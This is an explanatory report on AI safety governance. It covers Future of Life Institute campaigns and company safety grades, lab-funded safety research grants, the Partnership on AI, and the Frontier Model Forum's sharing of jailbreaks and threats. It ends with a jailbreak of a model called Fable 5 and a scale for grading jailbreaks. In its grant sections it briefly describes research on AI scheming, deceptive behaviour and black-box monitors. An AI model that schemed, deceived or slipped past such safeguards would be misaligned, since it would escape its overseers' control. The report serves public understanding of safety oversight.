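The institute addressed its next big statement, on 22 October 2025, mainly to governments and the public. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Unlike the 2023 letter, which named a minimum period, the statement set no date.

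The statement began with more than 700 signatories, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and now has 106,385, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. By November, only six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, and none of those companies' leaders had, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Peng Zhang of Z.ai, a Chinese lab, was the only chief executive to sign among the eight companies the institute checked.

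| Year | Main request | Signatures | Who signed from the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More research on making AI safe and beneficial | Over 8,600 | DeepMind's founders and researchers at several companies |
| 2017 | 23 principles, including cooperation to avoid corner-cutting | 5,720 | Leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI |
| 2023 | A pause of at least six months | 31,810 | A few researchers and the heads of smaller AI companies |
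| 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met | 106,385 | 15 employees of the three leading labs and the head of Z.ai |

As the institute asked more of the labs, more people signed its texts, but the leaders of the top labs stopped signing. The first two texts also came out of conferences that lab leaders attended, whereas the institute's staff wrote the pause letter, and most signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

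### Grading the labs

Since 2024 the institute has also published grades for AI companies. According to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, the first edition gave Anthropic a C and the other five companies D+ or lower. The post quotes Tegmark as saying that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". The fourth and latest edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

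For each indicator, the institute's staff collect company documents, research papers, test results and press reports, and they send every company a 35-question survey. For the indicator on outside testing, for example, they look for evidence that independent experts had meaningful access to a model before its release, and they ask in the survey whether those experts have financial ties to the company. Seven outside reviewers, including Russell, then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domain results.

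The reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and an American grading scale, on which a C is worth 2.0 points and an A 4.0:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | Yes |
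| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not included | F | No |

Existential safety, the weakest domain, covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

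Small changes in the grades don't mean much. OpenAI fell from C+ to C but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The institute had also added a new reviewer and two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, since the previous edition. Each reviewer's grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed. The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information and can't check what companies report about themselves.

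A company could also reasonably object to two of the ten indicators for information sharing, which are whether it has endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. It could argue that refusing to help a campaign group, or to support its campaign, is weak evidence about the safety of its models. If the ten indicators counted equally, each would make up one sixtieth of the overall score. Going from no credit to full credit on the survey would then add about 0.07 points, enough to lift xAI from an F to a D-, although the reviewers may have given the survey less weight.

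Mistral, the French company that scored lowest, objected on other grounds, telling AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without an answer. xAI also failed to respond, for the first time since the first edition. Participation has been fairly steady, with responses from five of eight companies for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine this time.

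It is hard to tell whether the Index has made any lab safer. Meta has the best claim to have improved, since it rose from sixth place to fourth and published a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that Meta and four other companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Less encouragingly, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026 and still came first in July, with the same overall grade as before.

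### The price of joining a lab

The institute's fellowships now discourage young researchers from working for the leading labs. Anyone who accepts one must acknowledge the institute's view that moving to a company that is racing to build AGI and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation is "a net negative for humanity", even if the job is on a safety team. Fellows who take such a job within two years of finishing must donate half of their gross pay each month, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and the institute agree on. The clause names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

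Suppose a former fellow earns $400,000 a year at one of these labs and pays 35 percent of it in tax. Without the clause, she would keep $260,000. Under the clause, she donates half her pay, which leaves her $130,000 if the donated half is untaxed and $60,000 if she gets no tax relief. Even $60,000 is more than the fellowship's stipend, but it is far less than her colleagues would keep. A fellow who waits two years before joining doesn't have to donate anything. It is unclear from the wording when the donations stop for someone who joins earlier.

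The institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. A student who hopes to work at a lab may avoid topics that would embarrass the lab, and losing half the salary would make such a job less tempting. The clause may also keep some talented people at universities, where they can publish without a company's approval.

The drawback is that labs would have fewer safety researchers trained with the institute's money. People such as Christiano, who went on to OpenAI, were probably the 2015 programme's most important link to the labs. A similar clause in his grant might have kept him out of OpenAI or cost him half his pay. Some good candidates may decline the fellowship because of the condition. The institute has published no figures on how many people turned it down or how many fellows joined a lab anyway, so the size of these effects is unknown.

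For now, the clause applies only to people who already have a fellowship. The institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and it has given no date for reopening. It hasn't said whether the clause contributed to this decision.

### What outside pressure gains and what it costs

Outside criticism could make labs more careful by damaging the reputation of those that rush. In the first payoff table above, a lab gains one point by rushing, whatever its rival does. Suppose a bad public reputation takes two points from any lab that rushes, through lost customers, recruits or political support. If its rival is careful, a lab then gets 3 points by being careful and 2 by rushing. If the rival rushes, it gets 0 by being careful and −1 by rushing. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither lab has to trust the other. An organisation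 that takes no money from labs is also freer to criticise them than an industry body funded by its members.

To deter rushing, the penalty for a poor ranking has to be larger than the gain from rushing, and there is little sign that it is. Despite the Index, four leading labs weakened their pledges to pause. A ranking also does little to stop companies from lowering their standards together, since customers comparing them will still see the same companies at the top.

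Labs now discuss ideas they once ignored, which is better evidence that outside pressure works. By mid-2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing down if their competitors did too. The institute had asked for something similar three years earlier. But AI had also become far more capable in the meantime, and this alone could have changed their minds.

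The main argument that criticism has reduced the institute's access to the labs is that their leaders no longer take part as they did at its 2015 and 2017 conferences. They would probably be less candid at a private meeting hosted by an organisation that wants to ban their main project. Five companies still answer the institute's survey, but this doesn't show much trust, because the institute publishes the answers in full and companies can leave out anything sensitive. Lost trust matters most for cooperation that depends on confidentiality, such as sharing security flaws.

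But the lab leaders' absence may have more to do with what the institute was asking for than with any dislike of the institute. In July 2026 employees of several labs published a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it, according to Notebookcheck. The letter did not require an immediate pause. The two labs supported it even though one of the two groups that organised it was Encode, whose president, Sneha Revanur, helps grade the labs as a reviewer for the Index.

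## Safety research funds paid for by AI companies

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for safety research outside their companies. It started with over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. No lab had paid for the 2015 grants, so the fund was a step towards cooperation, though an easy one. OpenAI has also given grants on its own, and several AI companies have contributed to the Alignment Project, a larger fund run by a British government institute.

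Joint funding makes most sense for research that is useful to several labs. Suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $400,000 to develop and would save each of four labs $150,000. No lab would pay for it alone, but if the four split the cost equally, each pays $100,000 and gains $50,000 overall. Labs have little motive, however, to fund research that would help the public but embarrass them, such as a study of how often they cut safety tests short before a launch. A joint fund will support such research only if the people running it are free to choose what to fund.

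### Two rounds of the AI Safety Fund

At first, the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, ran the fund for the Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies had founded earlier that year. According to the institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the philanthropic money came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum gives only a total, so outsiders can't tell how much the labs contributed.

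In its first round of grants, which began in April 2024, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on tests of AI models' knowledge of biology, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to spot deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

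The second round was open to universities, non-profits, independent researchers and some companies. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. Applications closed on 20 January 2025. In June Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum named the winners on 11 December, almost eleven months after the deadline.

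The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, which shared over $5.2 million. Judging by their titles, they fall into three groups:

| Subject | Recipients and projects |
|---|---|
| Biology | California Institute of Technology (detecting biological threats that mimic proteins), Faculty AI (automated attempts to get dangerous biological help from models), FutureHouse (tests of AI-designed experiments), SecureBio (whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm) |
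| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University (people's performance with and without AI tools), Nemesys Insights (a benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people), University of Illinois (risks from AI agents that can operate a computer) |
| Behaviour and oversight of AI systems | Apollo Research (monitors for scheming), FAR.AI (the gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities), Institute for Decentralized AI (oversight of networks of agents), University of Toronto (how groups of agents use sanctions) |

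Apollo's project concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The project's monitors are "black box", meaning that they use only a system's inputs and outputs. Outsiders can therefore build them without seeing the internal workings of a lab's model.

Several of the projects are uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people do something dangerous. If 35 of 100 volunteers can break into a test network with a model's help, and 20 of another 100 can do it with only a search engine, the model's uplift is 15 percentage points. If the second group had no internet access and only 5 succeeded, the uplift would appear to be 30 points. The choice of comparison group can therefore change how dangerous the same model appears, which is a good reason to want researchers who don't depend on the model's developer. The fund asked applicants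 to include robust comparison groups, such as people with internet access or expert coaching.

### What the grants have produced

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* highlights two products of the fund's first round. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to find out whether AI models can help with practical problems in virus research. It has 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, and SecureBio makes them available to labs' safety teams, regulators and academics. In the 2025 paper that introduced the test, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialities.

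This result was uncomfortable for OpenAI, one of the fund's backers, but it came out anyway. That is some evidence that the funding didn't suppress unwelcome findings, though it's limited because labs also have commercial reasons to be pleased when their models outperform scientists.

The second product is a set of about 1,000 prompts from Nemesys Insights for testing whether models would help someone cause harm with bacteria. Nemesys organised them by the steps an attacker would have to take, so that developers can see where a model would help most and put safeguards there first. When the annual report came out, the prompts and the related papers were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

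Both products meet a shared need, since every lab needs such tests and few have enough biologists to write them. A lab delaying or changing a model after a bad result on one of these tests would show a counterfactual effect, but the Forum reports no such case.

### OpenAI's own grants

OpenAI launched a programme of the same size in December 2023. According to *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI and Schmidt offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Universities, non-profits and individual researchers could receive $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year $150,000 fellowship, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline and welcomed people who had never worked on AI safety.

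One topic on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalisation, which bears on how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers can study a version of this problem now by using a weak AI model to train a stronger one. Suppose the weak model labels examples with 80 percent accuracy. If the strong model learns from those labels and reaches 90 percent, it has learned the task rather than only copying the weak model's errors. OpenAI also asked for work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might one day make an AI lie detector possible.

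The programme belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Grants from a single lab are vulnerable because a change of staff or priorities can remove the people who cared about the programme and knew its grantees. It is also hard to say what the $10 million achieved, because there appears to be no public review of the results comparable to Open Philanthropy's assessment of the 2015 grants.

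OpenAI's non-profit parent gives away larger sums, but mostly for purposes other than safety research. In its first round of grants since it became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, it awarded $40.5 million to more than 200 organisations, about $200,000 each, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for ways to reduce the risks of AI. Even a small part of that would exceed all the other funding in this section, but the foundation has not said how quickly it will spend the money.

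### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project to pay for work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The fund began with over £15 million from a group that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, and Canadian and British public bodies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and raised the total to £27 million (about $36 million), of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI.

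According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 teams from 42 countries applied, 101 reached the second stage and 60 received grants. Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks improving its proposal with an expert assigned by the institute. A panel that did not include these experts then judged the revised proposals.

The winning projects are more theoretical than the AI Safety Fund's. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems safe, including whether it helps to make a system forget some of what it has learned about its users. A Stanford group is working on a way to train models with more predictable results. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language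 so that people can follow the reasoning.

It's too early to judge the results, because the institute announced the awards only in February. The fund's future has since become less certain. The institute had promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* was telling applicants that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although other academic grants would follow. Researchers from the team that ran the fund have founded a non-profit, Resolution, with Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. It is unclear whether their move is related to the cancelled round.

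| Programme | Size | Who paid | Who ran the selection | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | $12 million | Four AI companies and philanthropists | Meridian, later the Frontier Model Forum | 23 in two rounds |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | OpenAI | $100,000 to $2 million each |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Governments, AI companies and philanthropists | UK AISI, with a say for each funder | 60 in one round |

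### Small sums beside philanthropy and company budgets

Philanthropists spend far more on AI safety than these funds do. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That is 42 times the AI Safety Fund's first round. The foundation has since awarded one organisation, Resolution, a grant of up to $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole budget. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is certain and $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs.

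The companies' own budgets are larger still. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $52.5 billion of capital spending for 2024, so it spent as much as both rounds of the AI Safety Fund, about $9.2 million, roughly every hour and a half. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, the news site DIGIT called £27 million "a rounding error" next to spending on faster AI and questioned how seriously the funders took the effort. It would be fairer to compare the funds with what each lab spends on in-house safety research, but labs rarely publish that figure.

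Some grantees have other sources of money. FAR.AI, one of the 11 winners in the second round, has raised over $30 million, more than three times what the fund has given to all its grantees, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. A grant of $600,000 would be about 2 percent of FAR.AI's total, so it could probably have done the project anyway. The money may matter more to a university department with no other funder in this field.

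OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's £5.6 million grant to the Alignment Project as a way to fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. The average award was about £450,000, so the grant would pay for about 12 additional projects, assuming the Alignment Project wouldn't have found the money elsewhere.

### Who chooses the topics, opens the models and controls publication

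A company that pays for research on its own products can influence the findings by choosing convenient questions, limiting access to its models or delaying publication, even if it never asks anyone to change a result. The three programmes differ in how they protect against this.

The AI Safety Fund concentrated on biology, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content such as faked images. Most of the dangers in these areas come from people who misuse a model or from the model itself. None of the topics covers decisions inside the labs, such as whether competition leads managers to shorten tests. The fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal, but this protects critics only if they work on one of the chosen topics, which don't include the labs' conduct.

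OpenAI makes a good case for giving outsiders more freedom. It argues that independent teams should pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", partly because today's main methods may stop working as AI advances. The Alignment Project, which spans mathematics, economics and cognitive science, fits this description better than the Superalignment grants, because those were mainly for work on OpenAI's own research agenda.

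Access to models is a harder problem. The AI Safety Fund supports only research on models that companies have already released. Grantees can often do this work as ordinary customers, so a lab can't easily stop a study by withholding special access. But they find flaws only after release, when it is too late to influence the decision to release the model and fixing it is more awkward. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders struggle to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. Some labs help by giving researchers credits for their own services. Thinking Machines, for example, offers up to $50,000 of credits on its platform (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits make research cheaper, but they also steer researchers towards the funder's models and tools.

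The AI Safety Fund prefers grantees to release their work openly but lets them restrict access if openness could cause harm or violate privacy. Few people would object to withholding instructions for making a biological weapon, but a lab could also cite potential harm to hide an embarrassing result, so it matters who decides. The Alignment Project has a standard contract for grants paid by the British government, but other funders may set their own terms, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. A researcher paid by a company could therefore face different conditions from a colleague in the same programme.

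The main safeguard in each case is an intermediary between the company and the researcher. The AI Safety Fund had one for less than two years. Researchers submitted their second-round proposals while Meridian ran the fund, but the Forum awarded the grants, and all six members of the Forum's board work for AI companies. The Forum has said that the selection was rigorous, but it did not name the reviewers. No one has shown that the companies favoured friendly applicants, but outsiders now have less reason to rule it out.

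A government institute is a stronger but imperfect intermediary. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. OpenAI says it did not influence the selection, which is plausible because it joined after the expert reviews, but the rule would let a company influence selection in a later round. UK AISI also has priority access to the labs' best models, and it might hesitate to offend the labs for fear of losing that access.

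Not all conflicts of interest involve companies. Bengio is one of the advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus, and the non-profit he founded received a grant. There is no evidence that he took part in the decision. But the guidance bars experts from the judging panel only if they helped an applicant, and it has no equivalent rule for advisers.

### Whether paying together led to other cooperation

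In March 2025, 17 months after the AI Safety Fund began, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Paying for the fund together may have built the trust needed for this agreement, but the order of events alone does not establish that.

The Forum itself more likely explains the agreement. From the start, its founders had given it the task of setting up a way to share information. By the time of the agreement, its members also included Amazon and Meta, which are not listed among the fund's contributors. The fund may have given the other four members some practice working together, but they also met regularly in the Forum's working groups, where they discussed the threats that the agreement covers.

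Joint funding led to more joint funding. Three of the AI Safety Fund's four original company backers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, went on to support the Alignment Project. Google is not listed as a supporter, although one of the project's advisers has a visiting post at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the project was not far below the $9.2 million that the AI Safety Fund had awarded in two years.

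The companies seem less committed to the fund they created together. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund has held only two rounds of grants, and the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. If the fund's total was $12 million, at most $2.8 million remains before running costs. The Forum has announced no new contributions from the labs. Some AI companies now prefer to choose grantees themselves. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI gave $1 million to 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI, selected from proposals it had requested (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*).

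## The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum awards grants and runs the information-sharing agreement that its six member companies signed in March 2025. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded almost seven years before the Forum, also admitted human rights groups and other critics of the industry, and tried to find positions that both sides could support.

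### Companies and critics in one body

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that founded the Partnership in September 2016. Four years later it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profits or civic and human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). It covered more subjects than the labs' later coalitions, including fairness, surveillance and AI's effect on the distribution of wealth.

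Partnership members Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition systems, while fellow members the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned for bans on the technology. In 2020 the Partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

The Partnership did oppose the use of algorithms in deciding whom to hold before trial. Judges in some American courts consult algorithmic estimates of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. There is little sign that the government listened, since in 2020 the federal Bureau of Prisons was using a similar algorithm to help choose prisoners for early release during the pandemic. The position also concerned courts and prisons, so it required little of the technology companies that had founded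 the Partnership.

Another product was a competition to build software that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. Facebook and Microsoft took part. Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership, gave this as an example of small changes companies had made because they were members. Their participation is some evidence that members used the Partnership's work, but companies that host other people's videos have their own reasons to want such software.

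Lyons also told VentureBeat that the Partnership's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies handled these issues internally, but she declined to name the companies. The Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders could not trace a paper's effect on a particular company.

### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019. It wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", and it regarded ethical principles as only a first step towards binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020.

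In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had seen no evidence that the Partnership changed the attitude of member companies or got them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so widely that their joint publications were of little use to Access Now, which wanted a ban on facial recognition and other mass surveillance technology.

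Lyons replied that her staff were working closely with companies to change their behaviour and that she expected results over the following year. The Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, and agreement among such different members took time. She defended its silence on facial recognition by saying that it decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

Access Now would probably have found any consensus-based body too timid, because companies that sell facial recognition won't easily agree to ban it. The complaint about company behaviour is harder to dismiss. Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, but the huge protests against racism and police violence at the time are a much more likely cause than the partnership, which had no position on the subject.

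### Who belongs to the Forum and who runs it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and no other company has joined since. The Forum's tasks are to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance safety research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information.

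Only companies that develop or deploy frontier models on a large scale can join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months, so companies somewhat behind the leaders can still qualify. For example, if the best model of that age scores 70 on a set of tests and the best new model scores 90, a company whose latest model scores 75 would qualify.

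According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, members must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, and support outside testing and research. They must have a safety review that could delay or suspend a model's release. This last condition goes further than anything in the Asilomar Principles because it requires a specific process that a company either has or lacks. But the published criteria set no minimum standard for the review and mention no penalty for a member that later weakens it.

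Members fund the Forum through fees and commit to supporting it for at least three years. Its operating revenue was $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Even if all of the 2025 revenue came from fees, the six members paid an average of only about $500,000 each, which would fund little independent inspection of six of the world's largest AI developers. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, but has a policy against lobbying.

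Each member company of the Frontier Model Forum has one seat on its board. Most of the six board members listed in the latest annual report work on policy or public affairs. At its launch, the Forum promised to set up an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds to help guide its strategy. Its current description of its governance mentions only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the board of company representatives.

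Much of the Forum's public work is guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports as of September 2026. A brief from May 2025, for example, describes an emerging consensus among companies about how much a model can know about biology before it needs further tests or stronger safeguards. If members adopt the same threshold, they can expect an explanation from a lab that ignores it.

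All six members have published a safety framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum may have made these frameworks more alike, but it probably wasn't the main reason companies wrote them, because they had also promised governments to do so. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its July 2026 Index that such frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

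### How the information-sharing agreement works

The Forum began with less formal information sharing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, the Forum alerted researchers at other member companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. Both companies had already decided to publish this information. Sharing confidential information was harder, and the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what they could share and what legal protection they needed.

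All members had signed the resulting agreement by 28 March 2025, when the Forum announced it in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

| Category | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; harmful material planted in training data |
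| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | The identity of a likely attacker; signs of an attack in progress |
| Capabilities of concern | Things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons; cyberattacks; acting without human control |

If a researcher at Anthropic found a prompt that got several companies' models to give instructions for making a nerve agent, the agreement would cover it because it is a jailbreak involving chemical weapons. It probably wouldn't cover a prompt that makes a model write insulting poems, because the agreement is for serious risks to national security and public safety.

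Anthropic can then decide whether to tell the others. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum says it enables companies to share information but doesn't mention a duty to do so. Anthropic can share the prompt through the Forum's confidential channel, which has legal and technical safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Only the six member companies may receive the prompt. It is unclear whether every warning goes to all six or only to the companies it affects.

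The recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting attackers, planning for incidents and doing safety research. Google could therefore test Gemini with the prompt and train the model to refuse it, but its sales staff couldn't use the prompt to persuade customers that Claude is unsafe.

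Governments, academics and civil society don't receive any information under the agreement, even though the Forum's founders wanted to include them. The Forum also plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, where the law requires a company to tell an authority that something has gone wrong. The Forum believes companies will share less if they fear fines, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, so joining a voluntary scheme shouldn't expose them to new reporting duties. It adds that near misses are often too minor for an official report but still useful to other developers. These arguments are reasonable, though they also suit companies that would like fewer legal duties.

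The third category carries its own risk, because a lab that warns that its new model can carry out cyberattacks without human help also tells its rivals how advanced the model is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing exactly how close a rival is can make teams less careful. The limits on use help only partly, because a recipient can't forget what it has learned when it decides how fast to move.

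### What members say they exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum published the first account of results in its *Progress Update* (February 2026), eleven months after the announcement. It reported that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might write. In its May brief, the Forum wrote that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

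The Forum hasn't published how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them or what they were about. Outsiders can't tell whether the recipients already knew about a flaw, whether they fixed it, whether a warning ever delayed a release, or whether members keep their most embarrassing problems to themselves. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of the agreement's use as "unclear", and the Forum's two later statements did little to clarify them.

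The Forum has good reason to keep individual warnings secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Yearly totals wouldn't carry that risk. The Forum could report, for instance, that members sent 40 warnings, 25 of them about flaws the recipients hadn't known about, and that the recipients fixed 20 of those flaws within a month. These figures would still come from the companies, but they would at least measure what the warnings changed.

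The agreement also leaves out several major developers, including xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese labs. An attacker blocked by one model's safeguards can try another model whose developer never received a warning. In February the Forum said it planned to test sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it still described this as an aim.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

One exchange between two members became public. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

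The government then told Anthropic that it would impose export rules on Fable 5, and the model became temporarily unavailable. Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), company officials argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted.

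It is unclear whether Amazon used the Forum's channel. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the two companies have other ways to talk. Even if Amazon did use the channel, the agreement as the Forum describes it would not have kept the matter between the companies, because the list of permitted uses limits what recipients do with a warning, and Amazon was the sender.

The episode could make labs less willing to let rivals examine their models, because a finding may stop a product launch. But if the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, telling the government would have been the responsible thing to do. The two sides had no agreed way to settle how serious it was.

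They may soon have one. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had worked on with companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving cyber defenders access to advanced models. The Forum later published a very similar draft of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Experts using the Forum's version give a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

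| What they score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | An attacker gets nothing that existing tools don't offer | The model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one with no safeguards |
| Scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of use | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
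| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money or special access | Anyone can look it up |

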